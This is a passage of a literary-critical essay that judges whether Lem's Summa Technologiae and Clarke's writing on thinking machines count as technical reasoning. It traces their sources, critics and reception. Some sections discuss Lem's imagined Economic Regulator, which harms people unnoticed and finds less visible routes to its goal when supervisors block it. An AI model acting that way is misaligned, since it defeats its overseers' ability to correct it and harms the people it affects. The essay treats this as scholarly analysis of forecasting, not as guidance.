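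Lem is also careless with Golem's numbers. According to the foreword, Golem thinks up to 400,000 times as fast as a human, but the instructions for visitors give a figure of more than a million. Yet Golem takes a few seconds to compose an hour's talk, which would take less than four thousandths of a second at a million times the speed of speech. These figures seem to be theatrical props, as Lem told Csicsery-Ronay was true of the mathematics he attributed to another fictional genius but never quoted.

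### Which came first

Jarzębski mostly treats the essays as the theory behind the stories. In *Eden* (1959), unknown rulers control a planet by banning words and distorting information, and Jarzębski reads the novel as an illustration of the *Dialogues*. He finds many serious ideas from the *Summa* in *The Cyberiad*, and says the essay-like part of *Golem XIV* continues the *Summa*'s chapters on intellectronics and evolution. Majewski also gives the essays priority. He considers the *Dialogues* and the *Summa* Lem's most important contribution to understanding how Western civilisation has changed, and mentions the fiction only in passing.

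The dates of publication support this for some pairs and not for others:

| Idea | Fiction | Nonfiction |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that governs people | The Phools, 1954 | *Summa*, 1964 |
| Rulers who control information | *Eden*, 1959 | *Dialogues*, 1957 |
| Planned changes to living bodies | *Eden*, 1959 | *Summa*, 1964 |
| Selection without a designer's goal | *The Invincible*, 1964 | *Summa*, 1964 |
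| Advice that nobody can check | *The Cyberiad*, 1965 | *Summa*, partly after 1964 |
| Believers inside a computer | "Non Serviam", 1971 | *Summa*, 1964 |
| Evolution as a poor designer | *Golem XIV*, 1973–1981 | *Summa*, 1964 |

*Eden* appears twice because Lem took one of its ideas from an earlier essay and discussed another at length five years later. A gap of one year is weak evidence of which came first, since Lem may have written a story long before it was published. Gaps of five or ten years are better evidence, and they include cases where the fiction came first and cases where the nonfiction did.

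Lem's account of how he worked also suggests that he did not first build a theory and then illustrate it. He told Csicsery-Ronay that he had begun each of his long nonfiction books without a plan and without knowing what it would contain. He wrote his fiction by trial and error. He compared himself to someone who tries to jump as far as possible without thinking about theories of jumping, much like the engineer in the *Summa* who clears a ditch without calculating.

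Other readers use the stories as thought experiments. *The future of AI* (2021), an article on *The Cyberiad*, looks in them for questions people should ask before entrusting their lives to AI. Lem agreed that many of his works could be read as models of situations, and mentioned the computer models scientists use when they can't calculate something directly, such as the formation of galaxies. But a computer model can show that its maker was wrong, whereas the Phools become discs because Lem decided that they would. Lem raised a question in the story, and in the essay ten years later he worked out how such a thing could happen. For "Non Serviam" and *Golem XIV*, however, the essay came first.

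A third view is that the essays and the stories can't be separated. Majewski writes that Lem's work is too literary for scientists and not literary enough for literary critics, so nobody knows how to classify it. Szabó (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Life's Work of Stanisław Lem*, traces Lem's ideas about robots, cybernetics and self-aware machines through all his work. The essays and the stories are also hard to tell apart by subject matter. The *Summa* contains a planet-sized gramophone and children with tails, while *Golem XIV* has hardly any plot and contains a long argument about genetics.

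Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that there was "nothing fantastic" about his nonfiction books. He conceded that their speculation might count as a kind of fantasising, but said they differed from his fiction because they expressed his convictions. This distinction settles who has to answer for a claim. Lem has to answer for his own prediction that science will run out of scientists, but he can disown the prediction that a government will hand its strategy to a computer, because it belongs to Dr Sciss, a character he invented.

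## Whether the two books count as technical reasoning

Kołakowski reviewed Lem's *Summa* in November 1964 for *Twórczość*, Poland's leading literary monthly, under the title "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"). He admitted that he couldn't properly judge the book and praised its intellectual qualities. Kolwas's Warsaw thesis on the quarrel, *Kołakowski i Lem* (2010), lists three things in the book that made Kołakowski impatient.

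Kołakowski's main complaint was that Lem mixed information with fantasy. He objected to the tone, which made ideas about the far future sound as realistic as plans for a new bridge over the Vistula. In Poland, he joked, people who dreamed of technology dreamed of lifts that ran for weeks without breaking down and razor blades that shaved. He had nothing against science fiction, which he thought usefully reminded people that seemingly permanent features of their world could change.

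Bad lifts in Warsaw are no evidence about what machines can ever do, but the complaint about tone is serious. Kołakowski noticed that Lem had protected his predictions with many a "maybe" and "if". Those words don't tell a reader how likely anything is. Suppose a forecast depends on five steps in succession, and each has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole is

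$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%.$$

An author who writes "perhaps" at each step and then discusses the outcome for ten pages can easily make that outcome seem much more likely than it is.

Kołakowski also called Lem "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning someone who believes that technology can solve every real human problem. Lem replied that he was an ideologist of technology only in the way that a person in a dinghy at sea is an ideologist of oars and sails. Majewski quotes a passage in which Lem explains that he had called another technology the only cure for a technology's harmful effects because he thought this was true. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, also rejects the label, because Lem warned against government by machines. The chapter on intellectronics supports both Lem and Leś, since after his example of the Economic Regulator, Lem advises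 against putting such machines in charge.

Kołakowski had better grounds for saying that Lem dismissed metaphysical questions as unreal because nobody could test the answers. Kołakowski thought people needed such questions, whereas Lem compared their psychological benefits to those of painting a wart with dye. A better mechanism or more data would not have settled this disagreement about what matters to people.

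Kołakowski also complained that Lem had too much faith in cybernetics. This complaint bears directly on whether the *Summa* is technical reasoning, because Lem takes most of his mechanisms from cybernetics.

### The debate of 1965

The journal *Studia Filozoficzne* published a discussion of the *Summa* in 1965, with a long reply by Lem. He conceded that he wasn't a professional specialist in any of the fields the book covers. The philosopher Wacław Mejbaum criticised the idea of black boxes. According to Leś, Lem wrote that Mejbaum's position astonished him and was almost a frontal attack on modern cybernetics.

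An attack on a whole science can still be right. A critic of black boxes may mean that a machine nobody understands gives its owners answers but not knowledge. Lem himself had a similar worry about the gnostic machine, whose theories might be too large for anyone to follow. If the critic means instead that nobody can get useful work from a machine without understanding it, trained neural networks have since disproved the claim.

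Leś thinks Lem wanted people to develop his ideas, but that specialists corrected his terms and methods instead. Bereś (2006), in *Ita dixit Lem*, is more impressed by the same discussion, and recommends it to anyone who doubts that Lem knew as much as several research institutes. The corrections may have disappointed Lem, but they count in his favour, because specialists can correct a claim only if it is clear enough for them to see what is wrong with it.

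### The forecast Lem checked himself

Kołakowski was especially doubtful about phantomatics, Lem's name for artificial experiences that nobody can tell from real ones. He regarded it as pure fantasy. Wojewoda (2018), in *Człowiek w fantomatycznym świecie*, explains that feedback separates phantomatics from art. A cinema audience can't change the film, whereas a phantomatic machine responds to whatever its user does.

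In 1991, when companies were already selling virtual-reality headsets, Lem claimed that he had been right. Half of his article "Thirty Years Later", in the popular science magazine *Wiedza i Życie*, consists of passages from the *Summa*. He was angry that Kołakowski had recently reprinted the review in a collection without changing his mind.

Lem's evidence included a rule at the company W-Industries that forbade employees to drive for half an hour after using a driving simulation. Kolwas accepts this as enough to show that people might confuse the simulation with real driving. But a sailor can sway on the quay after a long voyage without believing that he is still at sea. The rule suggests that a simulation can upset drivers' reactions, but not that they mistake it for a real road.

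Kołakowski answered in a letter to the magazine that he had never denied that illusions could improve. He said that anyone who wanted to spend an evening with the young Greta Garbo without feeling that something was wrong would still have to wait. He also made fun of Lem for feeling that humanity didn't admire him enough.

Lem later admitted that he had "sinned with triumphalism". In a 1996 book he compared his phantomatics to a new Mercedes, and the virtual reality of the time to the three-wheeled steam carriage that Nicolas Cugnot built in 1769. The comparison is fair, because Cugnot's carriage proved that a vehicle could move without a horse but was impractical for long journeys.

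Lem's claim of success fits badly with his other descriptions of the book. He writes at the beginning of the *Summa* that the possibilities he discusses may have very little chance of coming true, and Kolwas quotes an interview in which Lem said he did not claim his writing was a forecast. A success can't count in his favor if a failure wouldn't have counted against him. He can fairly make the smaller claim that one working headset refutes anybody who thought the idea impossible.

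Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, write that Lem foresaw the future of information technology better than most scientific experts. A writer in Electronic Book Review finds it convincing that his phantomatics anticipated virtual reality. One good example is enough to support the claim about virtual reality, but comparing Lem with experts requires counting failures as well as successes. Suppose a novelist makes 100 forecasts and gets 20 right, while an engineer makes 5 and gets 3 right. The novelist's admirers have nearly seven times as many successes to quote, although the engineer's forecasts were three times as likely to be right.

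### What Lem thought he was writing

Lem's chapter on intellectronics contains no equations. He says that its argument rests on "thoroughly researched facts", but also that everything in the argument apart from the slowing growth curve is "pure fiction".

The descriptions are compatible if Lem means his arguments to be conditional. Engineers calculate what would happen to a bridge under a load it will probably never carry, and their answer can still be right or wrong. In the same way, Lem can invent a machine that runs an economy and make a serious claim about what it would do.

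To refute a conditional claim, a reader has to find a case in which the condition holds but the result doesn't follow. Readers can do this with some of Lem's claims. For example, a production plan that a supervisor can check with a short proof refutes his assumption that people could never judge a Coordinator's plan without another machine.

Conditional arguments don't help anybody decide what to prepare for, though, because they leave out how likely the condition is. In a 1972 letter, which Majewski quotes, Lem said he preferred "utterly extreme possibilities" and didn't worry about how realistic they were.

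By then Lem had attacked both science fiction and futurology, the two fields in which a reader might have placed him. *Science Fiction and Futurology* (1970) covers more than 400 science fiction writers, and in it he calls the genre a vulgar mythology of technological civilisation. He softened some of these judgements in the 1972 edition. In his 1972 letter he denies ever having done futurology as the futurologists understood it. He says they described the future, while he preferred to be a "normativist", someone who deals with what ought to happen.

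Lem had already made a good case in the *Summa* against the common method of forecasting by imagining more of what we already have. Konior quotes his question about what a caveman would expect of the future, and his answer: "Huge, magnificently hewn stones." Lem sometimes made the same mistake himself, as with the intelligence quotient of 10,000.

### Clarke's satellites and Clarke's machines

Clarke's career allows a more direct comparison, because he wrote about satellites with equations and about thinking machines almost without them. In "Extra-Terrestrial Relays", his 1945 article for *Wireless World*, he needed to know how far from the Earth a satellite must be to go round it once a day. Newton's laws give the distance from the Earth's centre as

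$$r = \left(\frac{GMT^2}{4\pi^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 42{,}000 \text{ km},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the mass of the Earth and $T$ is the length of a day.

Clarke then worked out how powerful a transmitter the satellite would need. If a simple aerial sends out $P$ watts, the strength of its signal at a distance of $d$ metres, in volts per metre, is

$$e = \frac{6.85\sqrt{P}}{d}.$$

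Clarke assumed that a signal of 50 millionths of a volt per metre was enough for good reception. At 42,000 kilometres, a simple aerial would need about 94 kilowatts to provide this, and most of that power would go into empty space. He estimated that an aerial aimed at the Earth would need only an eightieth as much, or about 1.2 kilowatts, which is less than many electric kettles use.

A sceptical reader could change any of these figures and work out the result. If reception needed a signal twice as strong, the transmitter would need four times the power, or 4.8 kilowatts, and the plan would still work. Clarke was wrong about much of the engineering. He imagined space stations with resident crews to replace burnt-out valves. Engineers instead built small satellites without crews, but they used the orbit he had calculated.

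In the 1962 chapter, Clarke's figures for electronic parts support his claim that a machine could be small and fast. To show that it would also be intelligent, he needed a measured threshold like the 50 millionths of a volt, but nobody knew what to measure or how much of it a machine required.

This was hardly Clarke's fault, since he calculated where the science allowed it. He also wrote the two pieces for different readers. An engineer who read *Wireless World* might write in about a wrong figure, but few *Playboy* readers would. Still, the comparison shows that we can infer little about a particular argument from its author's training, since Clarke, with the same knowledge of physics, produced both a design that others could check and a prediction that they couldn't.

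People who later scored the predictions in *Profiles of the Future* disagreed about how well Clarke did, but they were judging whether his predictions came true, not how he reasoned. If machines one day surpass people at everything, a scorer will mark the chapter correct, even though it doesn't show how speed leads to intelligence.

### Four arguments under three tests

The tests were whether the author states the premises and their sources, whether a mechanism leads from the premises to the conclusion, and whether the conclusion could turn out to be wrong. The results are mixed for Clarke's arguments about speed and cooperation, and for Lem's about the designer's paradox and the Economic Regulator.

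| Argument | Premises | Mechanism | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke: speed alone may defeat human control | Stated, from Wiener and from electronics | Yes, delay in correction | Hardly, because he says only "might" |
| Clarke: more intelligence brings more cooperation | Asserted | None given | Yes, easily |
| Lem: a designer can get past the limits of a written program by using a black box | Stated, with weak examples | Yes, trial and selection by results | Yes |
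| Lem: an Economic Regulator would do harm despite its supervisors | Mostly invented | Yes, in detail | Only for a machine like the one he describes |

Clarke's argument about speed would pass all three tests if he had made a bolder claim that accident records could disprove. He could have written that any machine able to do serious damage faster than its operator can react will eventually do so unless it has an automatic brake.

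Clarke's claim about cooperation, by contrast, is falsifiable, since a series of increasingly intelligent and increasingly hostile machines would refute it. But a falsifiable prediction, such as an astrologer's forecast of a flood next Tuesday, becomes part of a technical argument only when someone gives a reason to expect it. Clarke gives none beyond his dislike of stories about hostile machines.

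Lem's designer's paradox is better technical reasoning than its image of a man lifting himself by the hair suggests. His premise about written programs was clear enough for Deep Blue to show that it was wrong for chess. His solution, the black box, has worked for neural networks, though his own examples gave little reason to expect that.

The Economic Regulator has the most detailed mechanism of the four and the least evidence. Lem invented the machine, both drugs and both genes. He shows that a regulator could harm people without anyone noticing, but not how often this would happen, which a government would want to know before using one. Researchers could get some idea by letting a learning program run a simulated economy while supervisors veto any plan they consider harmful, then counting how often the program's next plan does harm that the supervisors miss. If it rarely did, even over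 thousands of plans, Lem's argument would be much weaker.

### Analogies and mistakes

The best reason to call parts of both books technical is that readers can find definite mistakes in them. Lem concludes that everybody would be a scientist in fifty years, and Clarke that the year 2001 is as distant as the 1890s, but neither conclusion follows from the growth rate or doubling rule used to reach it. Readers couldn't find that kind of mistake in *Solaris*, because Lem doesn't use figures in the novel to argue for a conclusion.

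Both men also name sources that a reader can look up. Lem draws on Price for the number of journals, on Beer for the steel mill, and on Ashby for the intelligence amplifier. He also quotes Taube, who disagreed with him. Clarke uses von Neumann's calculation of how efficient electronic cells could be.

The best reason not to call the two books technical reasoning is that both men rely heavily on analogy. Clarke thinks people will give way to their tools because the ape-men gave way to theirs. Lem thinks engineers can multiply intelligence a hundredfold because they have done so with muscle power. According to Leś, the critic David Wittenberg sees the *Summa* as a heroic adventure in reasoning by analogy, which people read to admire rather than to use.

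Lem knew this was a weakness. When the critic Henryk Markiewicz reviewed a later nonfiction book, *The Philosophy of Chance* (1968), he listed four "demons" that ruled it: analogy, infinite regress, free association and too many technical terms. Lem admitted that he had been carried away by each new model and so contradicted other parts of the book. Leś finds the same demons in the *Summa*. Its chapter on intellectronics has at least one such conflict, since Lem advises against government by machines but also forecasts it.

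Some analogies are good reasoning, however. A thermostat that reacts to old readings looks little like a planning office that reacts to old reports, but the same equation describes both if each corrects the whole of the last reported error. Swings in one are then a reason to expect swings in the other, and an economist can check whether the planners really behave that way. No such equation supports the comparison between intelligence and muscle power.

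Lem's comparisons are therefore most useful when he takes them from the theory of feedback, though someone still has to show that the equation fits. An organism's temperature, for example, has a normal value, and it is easy to see when the body has restored it. But people may disagree about what the normal value is for a society, or whether there should be one. Kołakowski's doubts about cybernetics are strongest here.

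Wojewoda reads the *Summa* as an amusing thought experiment written in a scholarly tone. She compares it with Karl Popper's account of science, in which a hypothesis may begin as a fantasy but scientists must then narrow it, put it in logical order and try to refute it. Lem does much of the narrowing and ordering himself but mostly leaves experiments to others. With his Cosmic Gramophone, he also goes some way towards refuting his own rule by looking for a machine that would pass his test without being conscious.

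Majewski concludes that Lem combines pieces of knowledge in a way that is "neither scientific nor unscientific". This is a fair description of the whole book, but some parts can be tested. Economists can check the passage on the growth of science against their own figures, though nobody can check the passage a few pages later about civilisations that retire into artificial worlds.

### Who read the books

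There is little evidence that either book changed the course of AI research. Clarke seems to have taken more from researchers than they took from his nonfiction. He drew on Wiener in 1962, and on Good and Minsky in his 1968 essay. Good did, however, remark in his 1965 paper that people seldom discussed the consequences of an ultraintelligent machine outside science fiction, and that the genre was sometimes worth taking seriously.

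Clarke's influence is much easier to find through HAL than through his nonfiction. In *HAL's Legacy* (MIT Press, 1997), computer scientists compared HAL's abilities with those of real machines. They wrote about the character from the film and novel, not about the chapter on machines in *Profiles*.

Lem's nonfiction had a warmer reception in the Soviet Union, where a Russian translation of the *Summa* came out in 1968. Okołowski's *Stanisław Lem* (2003) names the scientists who received him there, including the Nobel prize-winning physicists Ilya Frank and Pyotr Kapitsa and the head of the space programme, Sergei Korolev. These meetings show that the scientists thought him worth talking to, but not that any of them built or designed something differently because of him. Some of the influence went the other way, since Konior says that conversations with Soviet physicists and astronomers in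 the early 1960s revived Lem's hopes of a scientific career.

Lem's stories reached English-language readers before his nonfiction did, as Clarke's had. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett included three of them, "Non Serviam" and two from *The Cyberiad*, in *The Mind's I* (1981), a collection about minds and machines that many people in AI read. A complete English translation of the *Summa* did not appear until 2013. Leś reports that the American scholar N. Katherine Hayles blames Lem for much of the delay, because he doubted that American translators could manage the book.

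By the time the translation appeared, other writers had written about some of the same ideas. Lem complained that *Darwin Among the Machines*, by the historian George Dyson, was decent work but had come out thirty years after his own. Leś points out that Dyson was developing an idea from an 1863 essay by the English novelist Samuel Butler, so Butler preceded Lem by a century. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) also resembles the *Summa*, since Kelly treats nature as an engineer whom people might copy and then surpass. Kelly mentions one of Lem's stories but not the *Summa*.

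Someone who attended a transhumanist conference in San Francisco in 2007 later asked around and found that very few of the other attendees knew the *Summa*, or even Lem's name. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence. Even the 2016 LessWrong post that credited Lem with foreseeing an AI arms race quoted a detective novel.

### A common source

If later researchers hadn't read the *Summa*, their agreement with Lem might seem to show that he and they had discovered the same dangers independently. That would be a reason to take the dangers more seriously. Suppose a careful thinker is three times as likely to raise a particular worry if it is justified as if it isn't. Two such thinkers who reach it separately multiply the odds that it is justified by

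$$3 \times 3 = 9.$$

If Lem and Clarke both took the worry from the same earlier writer, the odds only triple, because their books add no evidence beyond that writer's.

Lem had access to Western books when he wrote the *Summa*, since he quotes Taube in it at length. Okołowski writes that, besides Wiener's *Cybernetics*, Lem read Claude Shannon's work on information theory at Choynowski's seminar, where he also composed the first of his *Dialogues* with a colleague. According to Konior, Lem's Russian translators later helped him get newer, much-debated books on cybernetics. This evidence contradicts the science fiction author Marek Oramus, who says in Culture.pl's *Sci-Fi Author Marek Oramus on Stanislaw Lem* that Lem wrote the *Summa* with practically no access to Western material.

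Clarke had also read Wiener, as had many of the founders of AI research. Wiener had warned in print in 1960 that a machine may pursue the wrong goal or act too fast to be stopped, so when Lem, Clarke and a later researcher all give these warnings, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Lem's own additions are better candidates for independent discoveries. Wiener's article doesn't include Lem's supervisors, who learn to obey the machine because its advice keeps turning out better than their own decisions, or his regulator, which finds a new and less visible route to its goal whenever its supervisors block the old one. If people who had never heard of Lem later described the same problems, their accounts and his support each other to some extent, though both may have started from the same facts about bureaucracies and markets.

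Lem took over the concepts of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which is full of difficult mathematics, but left out the equations. *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025), a talk by an amateur researcher, starts by asking how Lem understood such a mathematical subject. Majewski, who writes about Lem's cybernetics at length, says he can't follow the mathematics and will treat it as a "black box".

Leaving out the mathematics limited what Lem could conclude. Ashby's law takes one line to write down, and with even a rough estimate of the quantities in it, he could have said whether an economy needed one machine at the top or whether thousands of smaller ones would do. Instead he writes that society will be too complex for human brains, without estimating how complex.

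### Recent readers

Majewski thinks the chapter on intellectronics has aged worst, because computers developed completely differently from how Lem expected. Majewski's book first came out in Polish in 2007, when a reader had good reason to think Lem had expected the wrong kind of machine. Five years later, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and AI soon came to centre on machines that nobody fully understands.

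Konior, writing after that change, finds the same chapter up to date. She suggests that gnostic machines arguably exist already, in the form of deep learning systems that nobody can interpret, such as AlphaFold. This goes a little too far, because a gnostic machine was supposed to produce theories, and AlphaFold produces predictions. Similarly, a sailor can look up the time of high water in a tide table that contains no theory of gravity. Konior also writes that such systems work outside the principles of causal explanation, but their weights and inputs cause their outputs through ordinary computation.

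Konior is mainly interested in what she calls existential technologies, which change what people are or how they know things rather than just helping or harming them. Language is her best example. She values Lem because he doesn't assume that people can steer such changes towards goals they chose beforehand. Her reading is philosophical and doesn't depend on whether his calculations were right. She also reports that Lem called the *Summa* "a dreadful text full of showing off", while the biophysicist Peter Butko has ranked it with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

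The journal *Science Fiction Studies* published several articles on the *Summa* in 2013, after the translation appeared. As Leś summarises them, Hayles notices that Lem keeps turning his examples into "small fictions", and she prefers *The Cyberiad*, where he drops the restraint he showed in the essay. Csicsery-Ronay sees no sharp boundary between the *Summa* and essay-like novels such as *Golem XIV*. He also says that Lem did not read the positions he criticised carefully, which is a good reason to look up Lem's opponents before accepting his account of them. Paweł Frelik points out that Lem largely ignores politics. This is a gap in a chapter about who should run the economy, since somebody has to choose the Regulator's goals and different groups will want different ones.

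Leś places the *Summa* with Lem's fiction, as part of the legacy of *Solaris*, and observes that even Lem's nonfiction mainly attracts literary scholars. These scholars have good reason to study how Lem moves from one image to the next, but less reason to work out whether someone who buys half the tickets in Lem's lottery example could really win none of the thousand prizes.
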